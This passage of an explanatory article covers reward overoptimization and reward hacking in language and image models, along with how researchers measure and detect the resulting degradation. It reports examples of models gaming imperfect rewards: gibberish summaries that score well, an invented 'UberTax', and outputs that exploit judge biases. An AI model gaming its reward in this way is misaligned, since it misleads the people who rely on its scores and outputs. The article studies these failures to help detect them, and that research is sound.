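# Sudden and gradual degradation when models are optimized against imperfect rewards

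## What does it mean to optimize a model against an imperfect reward?

Developers of language models, image generators and control software often finish training by optimizing the model against a reward, which is a number that a scoring rule gives to each of the model's outputs. An algorithm adjusts the model to raise these numbers. The scoring rule is almost always an imperfect measure of what the developers want. It is close enough to be useful, but with enough optimization a model can raise its score while its work gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects this problem to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The quality of the outputs can decline gradually over most of a training run or drop within a few steps.

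### A summarizer and its judge

Summarization is a convenient example because anyone can read the outputs and see what went wrong. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) started with a language model that already wrote passable summaries of Reddit posts and tried to improve them. The model being trained is called the *policy*. It gives a probability to each possible output, which here means each possible summary of a given post. The researchers wanted summaries that would tell someone who hadn't seen the post what it said. How well a summary does this is its *true reward*. Judging it takes a careful human reader, and training needs far more judgments than people can supply.

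So the team showed paid labelers pairs of summaries of the same post and gathered about 65,000 comparisons. They used these to train a second network, a reward model, to give the higher score to the summary the labeler had picked. They then trained the policy to increase this score, which is called the *proxy reward*. Labelers preferred the summaries of a small policy trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation.

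The reward models also had biases. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, a smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher after the researchers added "What should I do?" to the end.

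A policy trained hard enough against such a judge will find its quirks. One of the team's policies, optimized much too far, wrote nearly the same gibberish whatever the post was about. Its summaries of posts by a man who wanted to take up gymnastics and a tenant with a broken fridge both said that somebody "stubbornly postponees" something, with a burst of question marks in the middle and a "pls" near the end.

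Measuring this kind of decline with human readers is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label the comparisons instead. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. The large model's score is a *gold reward*, a trusted score that stands in for the true reward and that training never uses directly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. These experiments measure how far a proxy departs from a larger model. That may differ from how far it departs from people, because the gold model presumably has quirks of its own.

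### How training raises a score

In reinforcement learning, the policy produces an output, the proxy scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This cycle repeats, often thousands of times, without ever using the true reward.

A score is only good or poor by comparison with something. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains an extra network to predict the score that the policy should expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, which drops the extra network and compares each output with its siblings. For one prompt, the policy samples a group of $G$ outputs, and the proxy gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each output then gets an *advantage*:

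$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the summarizer writes four summaries of one post and the judge scores them 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.22, so the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a summary receives that summary's advantage. The update makes the tokens of the two higher-scoring summaries more probable and those of the two lower-scoring ones less probable. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability very far in one update. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 outputs per question.

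The formula depends only on the ranking and spacing of scores within the group, so even if all four summaries are bad, those that score above the group average get positive advantages. If all four get the same score, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the learning signal fades. This happens when prompts are too easy or too hard, or when the policy's outputs have become too similar. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes tiny score differences count as much as large ones, which is a particular problem in image training.

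GRPO can be applied to image generators with one adjustment. Many of these generators always produce the same image from the same starting noise. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes how Flow-GRPO addresses this by adding randomness to the intermediate steps. This gives GRPO varied images to compare and a probability for each step that it can raise or lower.

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to optimize against a proxy. *Best-of-n sampling* doesn't change the policy's weights. It samples n outputs from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means stronger optimization, and Gao and colleagues went as high as 60,000. *Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, doesn't use a separate reward model. It uses pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, and trains the policy to raise the probability of the preferred output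 relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The imperfection is then in the pairs. In the usual form of DPO the pairs stay fixed, while GRPO keeps sampling new outputs from the policy as it changes, so it has more chances to produce outputs that nobody has checked.

Image generators can be optimized more directly. An image's score usually comes from a neural network that takes pixels as input, so a developer can calculate how the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. The developer can then pass that information backward through the generation process to adjust the generator's weights, which is called *backpropagating the reward's gradient*. Reinforcement learning uses only the fact that one image scored higher than another, while the gradient gives a way to change every pixel to raise the score, including changes that raise it for no reason a viewer would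 recognize.

### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Two quantities appear in almost every experiment on this subject. *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$. *Policy entropy* measures how spread out the trained policy's probabilities are, regardless of the starting policy.

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \qquad\qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y)\log \pi(y)$$

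In a simple example, the summarizer can give only two answers to a post, a concise summary or a padded one. At first, it writes the concise summary with probability 0.9 and the padded one with probability 0.1, and the judge scores the padded one higher. As training shifts probability toward the padded summary, the two measures change as follows (in nats, the unit for natural logarithms).

| Probability of concise / padded | KL from the start | Entropy |
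|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 (start) | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 1.76 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 / 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.06 |

In the third row, the policy has reversed its behavior, but its entropy is exactly what it was at the start, and only the KL divergence shows the change. A real summarizer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, so researchers usually calculate entropy token by token and average the results.

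KL divergence also serves as a brake. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the policy gave a summary more probability than the starting model did:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the post, $y$ the summary, $r$ the judge's score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. They added the penalty to discourage the policy from settling on a single kind of output and to keep the summaries close to those the judge was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. *DeepSeekMath* puts a similar penalty directly into the training loss.

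KL divergence is a limited measure of optimization pressure. For best-of-n, it is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, so KL values are not directly comparable between the two methods. They add that a policy can drift in ways that change neither reward. They also note that a very small, well-aimed change can alter behavior substantially while adding little KL, so a low KL value is weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

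### Where imperfect rewards come from

Reward models trained on human comparisons, such as the summarizer's judge, are the classic source of imperfect rewards. Labelers' tastes, limited data and chance correlations all distort their scores. Many developers now replace the labelers with an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. This is cheaper, but Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, argue that the score then reflects the judge's blind spots and stylistic biases, and that the policy can learn to exploit them.

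For mathematics and programming, developers can compute the reward with software, using a checker that compares the final answer with a known solution or a set of tests that a program must pass. These rewards seem safer because they don't depend on a rater's taste, but they are narrow. As Wang and colleagues note, a checker that checks only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented working.

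Image generators are trained against preference scores such as PickScore and HPS v2.1. These scores come from networks built to predict which of two images people would choose. Liu and colleagues think reward models for images are easier to exploit than those for text.

Control agents often train on hand-written objectives. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, study a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow of many human drivers. The designer wants short commutes and might choose average speed as the proxy. This is sensible when cars are driven in the ordinary way, because higher speeds then go with shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues think designers choose most proxies this way, by picturing a typical range of behavior and picking a score that works within it. Optimization then moves the policy outside that range, where the correlation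 may no longer hold.

### Reward hacking and plain instability

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward flat or lower it. Laidlaw and colleagues use a stricter definition: the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and optimizing the proxy must leave the true reward *below* what that base policy earned. Under this definition, a summarizer that improved over its base policy and then lost half the improvement has not hacked its reward, even though its summaries are worse than they were at their best.

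The possibility of reward hacking is very hard to rule out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally but rewards only cleaning the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, while the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. Skalse and colleagues proved that, when every possible policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. For any other proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, but the theorem doesn't establish whether training will make that change or how quickly.

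Training runs also fail for reasons unrelated to a flawed reward. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example. Large training systems commonly use one piece of software to generate outputs and another to compute updates, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same weights. In one run with a 30-billion-parameter model, performance improved at first but began to decline after step 280. Training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and the score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. Because training reward fell along with the held-out score, the policy was not exploiting the reward. A second run, identical except that the two sets of probabilities matched exactly, kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a held-out score of 0.534.

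In one experiment from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), the proxy reward for an answer was its agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts. Early on, training on this proxy did as well as training on the correct answers, or better. Later, the proxy reward kept rising while the share of rewards that matched the truth fell, as did performance on held-out problems.

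The direction of the proxy score is thus a useful first test, though it does not classify every case. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) is a practitioner's account of failed runs on small budgets. Verma separates collapse failures, in which the model stops exploring and its outputs become identical, from reward-driven failures, in which the score holds or climbs as the text degenerates. A policy can fail in both ways at once if it settles on a single kind of output that scores well.

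Ordinary instability shows up on the reward curve that developers already watch, but reward hacking does not. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs in which the proxy rose while the gap between it and a more trustworthy check steadily widened. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the proxy and the true reward climbed together until the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A developer who saw only the proxy would see it rise in both cases, and could not tell whether quality was declining slowly or about to collapse. Developers therefore need to know what else to measure, and whether it would reveal the difference before the damage is done.

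## When is a decline sudden and when is it gradual?

The same training run can look like a slow decline or a collapse, depending on how someone measures and plots it. The same ambiguity arises in research on *concept drift*, meaning change over time in the data that a deployed model receives. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) defines the width of a change as the distance between its start and its end, and an abrupt change has a width of zero. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) calls a change abrupt if it lasts no longer than a chosen limit, and gradual if the amount of change within any window of a chosen length stays under a second limit. It leaves the limits open because suitable values depend on the data. Some changes fit neither description, such as a decline that takes 1,000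 steps but arrives in three large drops.

A similar measure for training runs is $w$, the length of the shortest stretch of training that contains 80% of the total loss of quality from peak to low point. The decline is sudden if $w$ is a small fraction of the run and gradual if it is a large one. Leaving out the other 20% stops a long tail of small losses from inflating $w$. There is no natural cut-off. Few people would dispute that a decline over 2% of a run is sudden or that one over 50% is gradual, but for values in between it is better to report $w$ than to choose a label.

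### Averages turn many jumps into a slope

In a hypothetical run of 1,000 steps, a model is tested on 100 prompts and answers them all well at first. Each answer then goes from good to bad in a single step and stays bad. In one version, these changes are spread evenly over 500 steps, and in the other they all happen within 20 steps.

| | Flips over 500 steps | Flips within 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
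| Fall in the average, per step | 0.2 points | 5 points |
| Width $w$ | 400 steps | 16 steps |
| Steps from 10% bad answers to 50% | 200 | 8 |

Each prompt fails abruptly in both versions, and only the timing differs. A gradual decline in the average therefore doesn't show that individual answers are getting worse gradually. A developer who followed one prompt through the slower run would see it fail suddenly while the average fell slowly.

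Psychologists know this problem from learning curves, which go up instead of down. Smith and Ell (2015), in *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, simulated 50 learners who each jumped at once from about 50% correct to nearly perfect, but at different times. The average rose smoothly, even though no individual learner improved that way. When Smith and Ell aligned the learners at the moment each one passed a fixed criterion, the average showed the jump again. This method can exaggerate the jump, because the criterion keeps high scores out of the stretch just before it and low scores out of the stretch just after. From further simulations, they concluded that this bias explained almost none of the 41-point jump they saw in human volunteers. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, describe the same smoothing from averaging across animals, and add that averaging over a whole session blurs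 a fast change even in a single animal.

Averaging over training runs can also make a sudden decline look gradual. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found in *SimHack* that repeated runs of the same training recipe start to hack at different steps, so a curve averaged over several runs will be smoother than the curve for any single run.

There is direct evidence of hidden jumps in language models, although it comes from ordinary pre-training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed the loss (the prediction error) on individual tokens across more than 100 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. A token's loss typically stays flat, drops over a short interval and flattens again, while the average over all tokens follows a smooth curve. They write the average's rate of improvement as

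$$L'(a) \approx \int p(\tau)\, g(a-\tau)\, d\tau$$

Here $a$ is the position on the horizontal axis, $g$ is the typical shape of one token's drop, and $p(\tau)$ is the density of tokens whose drop is centered at $\tau$. The formula also describes the 100 prompts, where $g$ is a one-step spike and $p$ is either 500 or 20 steps wide. The average moves suddenly only if the individual changes are short and happen at nearly the same time. The pattern held when the team plotted against the amount of data or the size of the model instead of training steps.

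Even one example's loss can combine several jumps. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) split each example's loss by the direction the model's weights were moving. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, this isolated the skill of carrying a digit, which they could not find by grouping examples according to their ordinary loss curves.

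These experiments track models that are improving. The same arithmetic applies to a decline under a flawed reward, but finding out whether such declines really consist of many small jumps requires checking outputs one by one. Cerqueira and colleagues distinguish two kinds of slow change. In one, an old state and a new state coexist while the new one becomes more common. In the other, a single state shifts continuously. A summarizer is changing in the first way if it ends 10% of its summaries with a flattering line, then 20%, then 40%. It is changing in the second way if every summary becomes slightly vaguer each week. The average score could fall identically in both cases, but anyone who reads 50 summaries will see the difference.

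### The choice of axes

A decline that looks sudden when plotted against training steps can look gradual when plotted against KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose quality falls by five points for every nat of KL. The policy drifts 1 nat over the first 900 steps, then becomes unstable and reaches 16 nats within the next 20. The plot against steps shows a loss of 5 points followed by a sudden loss of 75, while the plot against KL shows a constant rate of decline. Anyone who has to stop the run in time needs the plot against steps, but the KL plot is more useful for finding the cause. In this example, it shows that the reward does not become unreliable at any particular distance, so the cause to look for is whatever made the policy suddenly move so fast.

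When results are plotted against model size, each point is a separately trained model. If control agents switch to a harmful strategy above a certain size, the failure is sudden with respect to size, even if no single training run contains a jump. A behavior that is absent at 1 billion parameters and dominant at 7 billion may increase gradually between those sizes but look sudden because nobody trained the models in between.

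The measure on the vertical axis can also create jumps. If a ten-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, and errors are independent, then a fall in accuracy per token from 99% to 90% reduces the share of fully correct answers from about 90% to 35%. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such all-or-nothing scoring explains why larger language models appear to gain abilities suddenly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, accepts this explanation for some of the reported cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures.

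A continuous score is a good check on a sudden decline, but some jumps will still appear with one. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), three measures of performance on multiple-choice exams all begin to improve once pre-training loss falls below a certain value: accuracy, the probability of the correct choice and a squared-error score. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differ only in their random seed still fall into separate clusters when the score is continuous, in this case the largest loss on any token of the answer.

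### The gap between checks

Judging outputs is expensive, so developers often do it only every few hundred steps. Suppose a model breaks down over 90 steps, from step 410 to step 500, and its developer tests it every 200. At step 400 all the outputs are good, and at step 600 all of them are bad. A collapse in a single step or a decline over 190 steps would give the same two results, so the developer can conclude only that the change took less than 200 steps. If the plotting software joins the two points with a line, the plot shows a 200-step slope, which makes the decline look more gradual than it was.

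How sudden a decline looks also depends on when the tests happen to fall. If the 90-step breakdown begins at a random moment, a test has a 45% chance of falling within it. The decline then appears as two smaller drops covering 400 steps. Saved checkpoints let the developer go back and test the steps in between, so it makes sense to save checkpoints more often than one plans to test them.

### Onset and lead time

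To tell whether a signal gives warning of a failure, researchers have to know when the failure began. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that get stuck repeating themselves in the middle of a response. The *onset* is the first token of the loop, and the first alarm is the first token at which a monitor's score reaches its threshold. *Lead time* is the number of tokens from the alarm to the onset that follows it. In a training run, lead time is measured in steps, so an alarm at step 300 and an onset at step 450 give a lead time of 150 steps. An alarm at step 460 detects the same failure too late to give warning.

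Standard accuracy measures don't capture this difference. In experiments by De Negri and colleagues, one rule flagged a response only when it hit the length limit. This separated looping responses from healthy ones almost perfectly, but the rule could never flag a response before the loop began.

Researchers have to fix the alarm threshold before the test. After a run has finished, they can nearly always find a level that some signal crossed shortly before the damage, but the same level might raise an alarm in a dozen healthy runs. De Negri and colleagues choose the threshold on separate validation data. They take the lowest value that raises an alarm on no more than a set share of healthy responses, 5% in their main tests, and do not change it afterward.

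The threshold that defines the failure matters just as much, especially for gradual declines. With the 100 prompts, raising the threshold from 10% bad answers to 50% delays the onset by 8 steps in the fast version and by 200 in the slow one. In the slow version, the same alarm would gain 200 steps of lead time just from the change of definition. Deng and colleagues set the onset at the first step where at least half of the sampled outputs show reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, try 12 pairs of thresholds and get onsets that span 4 steps in one run and 142 in another. A wide span suggests that the change was gradual.

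### Following single prompts between checkpoints

Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, examined reward training prompt by prompt. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is how Stiennon and colleagues trained their summarizer. Abahana trained policies about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a proxy reward from a learned reward model. Two LLM judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 10. The most aggressive runs lasted 1,200 steps, with a checkpoint every 200. Comparing replies to the same 64 prompts at successive evaluated checkpoints gave 1,920 prompt-level transitions across all the training methods.

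Abahana's taxonomy has six classes. Five depend on whether the proxy and the first judge's score rise, fall or stay flat, and one of these, stable alignment, is not a failure. The sixth, evaluator gaming, is a separate flag for transitions where the two judges' scores move in opposite directions. A leftover "mixed" label covers cases where only the proxy or only the first judge's score moved. The counts below are for aggressive training, which used PPO without a KL penalty.

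| Class | Proxy | First judge | Transitions (of 256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable alignment | up | up | 26 |
| Reward hacking | up | down | 37 |
| Optimization collapse | down | down | 27 |
| Proxy under-alignment | down | up | 30 |
| Conservative stagnation | flat | flat | 10 |
| Mixed | only one of the two moves | only one of the two moves | 126 |
| Evaluator gaming (flag) | any | opposite to second judge | 24 |

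One run's replies to a question about tax software show what a hacking transition can look like. At step 1,000, the model named H&R Block and TurboTax. At step 1,200, it described "UberTax" and "LyftTax", which it had made up. The proxy reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

Aggressive training had the highest hacking rate of any setting, at 14.45% (37 of 256 transitions). Two variants that subtracted a penalty when the reward model was uncertain had rates of 11.3% and 10.9%, but the confidence intervals for both reductions include zero. The DPO models and the reference models, which had only learned to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning), showed no hacking, though neither score changed in 418 of their 512 transitions.

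It is hard to tell how much of the hacking is real. The tolerance for "flat" is $10^{-8}$, so practically any change counts as movement. Each judge also rated each reply only once, and a judge that might give the same reply either a 6 or a 7 will produce rises and falls that don't reflect any change in quality. If both scores had moved at random, each of the four classes where both move would have had about 30 transitions. The actual counts of 26, 37, 27 and 30 are well within what chance would produce. When Abahana required changes of at least 0.2, the number of hacking transitions across all settings fell from 127 to 86.

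Abahana's main finding is that averages can hide hacking. In 3 of 12 settings, the average scores at successive checkpoints never showed the proxy score rising while the judge's score fell, though the scores on individual prompts did. In one of these settings, the evidence is a single transition out of 128. Noise weakens the evidence in the other two as well, since it will cause some prompts to be classed as hacked even when the average shows no hacking. Abahana also argues that hacking concentrates on particular prompts, because it occurred repeatedly on 38 of the 64. But 127 events scattered at random over 64 prompts would also leave about 38 of them with two or more. It makes sense to follow individual prompts, since opposite changes can cancel out in an average, but these data do not establish how much hacking an average typically hides. They also do not show whether a reply got worse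 in one step or steadily, since some of the comparisons span 400 steps.

Abahana then tried to predict hacking before it happened. A logistic regression used a reply's scores, reward-model uncertainty, KL divergence, length, diversity and repetition at one checkpoint to estimate whether the next transition would be a hacking one. Its ROC-AUC was 0.821, meaning that it ranked a hacking transition above a non-hacking one about 82% of the time. But hacking made up only 6.6% of the test cases, and average precision, which measures how well the top of the ranking picks out the real cases, was 0.256. At the reported cut-off, the model flagged 79% of hacking transitions, and five of every six alarms were false. Abahana recommends using it to decide which prompts to examine more closely.

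Some of this predictive power may be an artifact of the definition. A high previous score from the first judge was the strongest predictor of later hacking, and a low previous proxy reward also predicted it. If a reply's judge score was high by chance and its proxy reward was low by chance, the judge score will tend to fall and the proxy reward to rise at the next reading, and that combination is labeled as hacking. The data were also split at random, so the same prompts and training runs appear in both the training and test portions. As Abahana acknowledges, the result doesn't show that the model would work on new prompts or runs. The study has no human ratings and no repeated runs with different seeds, and its policies are far smaller than current ones.

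### Sorting the common failures

Image generators show most of the failures that need to be classified as sudden or gradual. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained one generator against several different rewards. Rewards for matching the prompt led to simpler, less varied scenes built around the named objects. A human-preference score called HPS led to over-saturated colors. Distorted objects and duplicated limbs appeared under every reward. In the HPS run, the quality metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200, but they do not show when each defect appeared.

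The placements below are therefore provisional and rest mainly on how each failure can arise. A change that can affect every output a little at a time will usually be gradual, while a specific behavior that training reinforces whenever it appears can spread quickly.

| Failure | Usual form | Can be either? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of detail | Gradual | | Each image can lose a little texture |
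| Simplification | Gradual | | Scenes can lose background and objects bit by bit |
| Style drift | Gradual | | Color or tone can shift in small amounts |
| Shortcut takeover | Sudden | Yes | Usually spreads fast, but the onset of one formatting shortcut spanned 142 steps |
| Mode collapse | Sudden | Yes | Variety can shrink for a long time before outputs become near-identical |
| Artifacts | Sudden | Yes | Small distortions can accumulate, or a pattern can fill the image within a few steps |

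## Why does quality in language models often rise, peak and then slowly fall?

A learned reward model is usually right about ordinary outputs, so training a policy to score higher improves its quality at first. Further training favors outputs with unusually high scores, which the reward model is most likely to have overrated. Quality then rises more slowly, levels off and eventually falls. Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall closely enough to fit formulas to it, and much of the later work on language models builds on their results.

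### The shape of the curve

In their main experiments, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter instruction-following policy against proxies of many sizes, each trained on 90,000 comparisons. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. A gold reward below zero therefore means the policy is worse than before optimization.

Their formulas use $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n and reinforcement learning (RL), the gold reward is

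$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality rises and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fit the data better than the others they tried, rather than deriving them from a theory. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL, and it then predicted the results well up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula can't be right at the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

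The RL curve peaks where its slope is zero:

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Putting $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$ back into the formula gives a peak height of $\beta d^*$. At $c$ times the peak distance, the gold reward is

$$R(c\,d^*) = c\,d^*(\alpha - \beta\log d^* - \beta\log c) = \beta d^* \cdot c\,(1 - \log c)$$

At $c$ times the peak distance, the gold reward is therefore a fraction $c(1 - \log c)$ of its peak value, whatever the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, for example, the gold reward peaks at about 3.1 when $d^* \approx 10.3$, or about 106 nats of KL. At twice that distance, which is four times the KL, it falls to 1.9, or 61% of the peak. For best-of-n, the same steps give a peak at $\alpha/(2\beta)$ and a remaining fraction of $c(2-c)$.

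| Distance $d$ (peak = 1) | KL (peak = 1) | Share of peak gold reward, RL | Share of peak gold reward, best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 89% | 75% |
| 2 | 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 0% | below zero |

Best-of-n loses its gains over a shorter distance, but covering that distance takes a very large number of samples. If quality peaks at n = 100, doubling $d$ means raising n to about 5 million.

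A better proxy delays the peak. For RL, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every reward-model size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 106 nats to about 400 and raises its height from 3.1 to 5.0. Policy size had little effect on where the peak occurred. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

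### From KL to training steps

In the RL formula, quality falls gradually past the peak because the slope, $-\beta\log(d/d^*)$, starts at zero and steepens slowly. Developers see the decline over training steps rather than over $d$, so its speed also depends on how fast the policy moves.

In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly linearly. If such a run peaked at step 500, it would still have 61% of its peak gain at step 1,000. The steepest 80% of the loss would take up the last 290 steps, so $w$ would be 29% of the run. Adding a KL penalty made the gold reward level off earlier but didn't change the gold reward at any given KL, so the effect was much like stopping the run sooner.

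This steady pace comes from how those runs were trained. PPO discourages large changes in any one update, and Gao and colleagues credit this with making KL grow much more slowly. A less stable run can follow the same curve and still lose quality suddenly.

The curve is also an average over many prompts, and the results for single prompts are much less orderly. Gao and colleagues show the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy score of the winning answer never fell as n increased, but its gold reward dropped and then recovered. At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a sentence about tornadoes, at −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, at 0.55, the highest gold reward of all.

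The formula also does not rule out sudden degradation. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward deliberately, and warned that more capable models might change abruptly and break the trend. Even without deliberate manipulation, a model can quickly come to rely on a shortcut during training.

### The same curve in later experiments

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but quality still peaks and falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. In place of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. This win rate rose and then fell as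 KL increased. Runs with loose constraints did best after seeing a quarter of the data, and then got worse.

The RL formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the RL formula. The win rates clearly rise and then fall, but there isn't enough data to tell which formula describes the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to the DPO loss, which compares only the responses in the training pairs and so puts almost no limit on the probability of any other response. If a prompt has three possible responses, and one labeler preferred A to B while another preferred B to A, a policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B minimizes the loss, but so does a policy that always gives C, which no labeler saw. In a small test environment, all three methods moved substantial probability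 to sequences outside the data.

Model size mattered more here than it did for Gao and colleagues. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest one, trained with IPO, hardly declined, possibly because a DPO model also serves as the reward model, so a smaller model is worse at both scoring and generating responses.

The pattern also appears when an LLM judge grades answers against a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science questions, using a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, to provide the reward. Every 20 steps, that judge and a stronger one from another developer graded the model's answers to separate benchmark questions. The stronger judge's score served as the gold reward.

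| | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Peak gold score | 31.2%, near step 240 | 67.5%, near step 200 |
| Average gold score, steps 400–600 | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| Average training reward, steps 400–600 | 98.0% | 94.8% |

On the medical benchmark, the cheap judge's score kept rising, to 72%, while the gold score slowly fell, widening the gap between them from 29 points to 44. The science model's gold score fell much further, by about 22 points between its peak and step 600. A straight-line decline would have given an average of about 51% over steps 400 to 600, close to the actual 50.4%. This fits a steady decline, although an average can't rule out a steeper drop before step 400.

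Yang and colleagues suspected that the fixed rubric caused the decline, because a trick that satisfies one criterion earns its reward at every step. At each step, they left a random set of criteria out of the reward, with the same set left out for every answer in a GRPO group so that the scores stayed comparable. With about half the criteria removed, the late gold score averaged 30.1% on medicine and 57.4% on science. The peaks were about as high as before or slightly higher, so the main benefit was a slower decline, though the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

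Nearly all of these results come from one run per setting, and the stronger judge has flaws too. A constant bias in that judge couldn't make the gold score fall while the proxy rose, but a bias that grows as the model's style changes could. Every late science answer from the model trained on the full rubric reached the length limit, so some of the 22 points may reflect answers that were cut off.

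### Why noise alone doesn't make quality fall

It is tempting to explain the decline by saying that the proxy is noisy and the policy ends up chasing noise. Noise does explain why the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. The expected true reward of an output with score $s$ is

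$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

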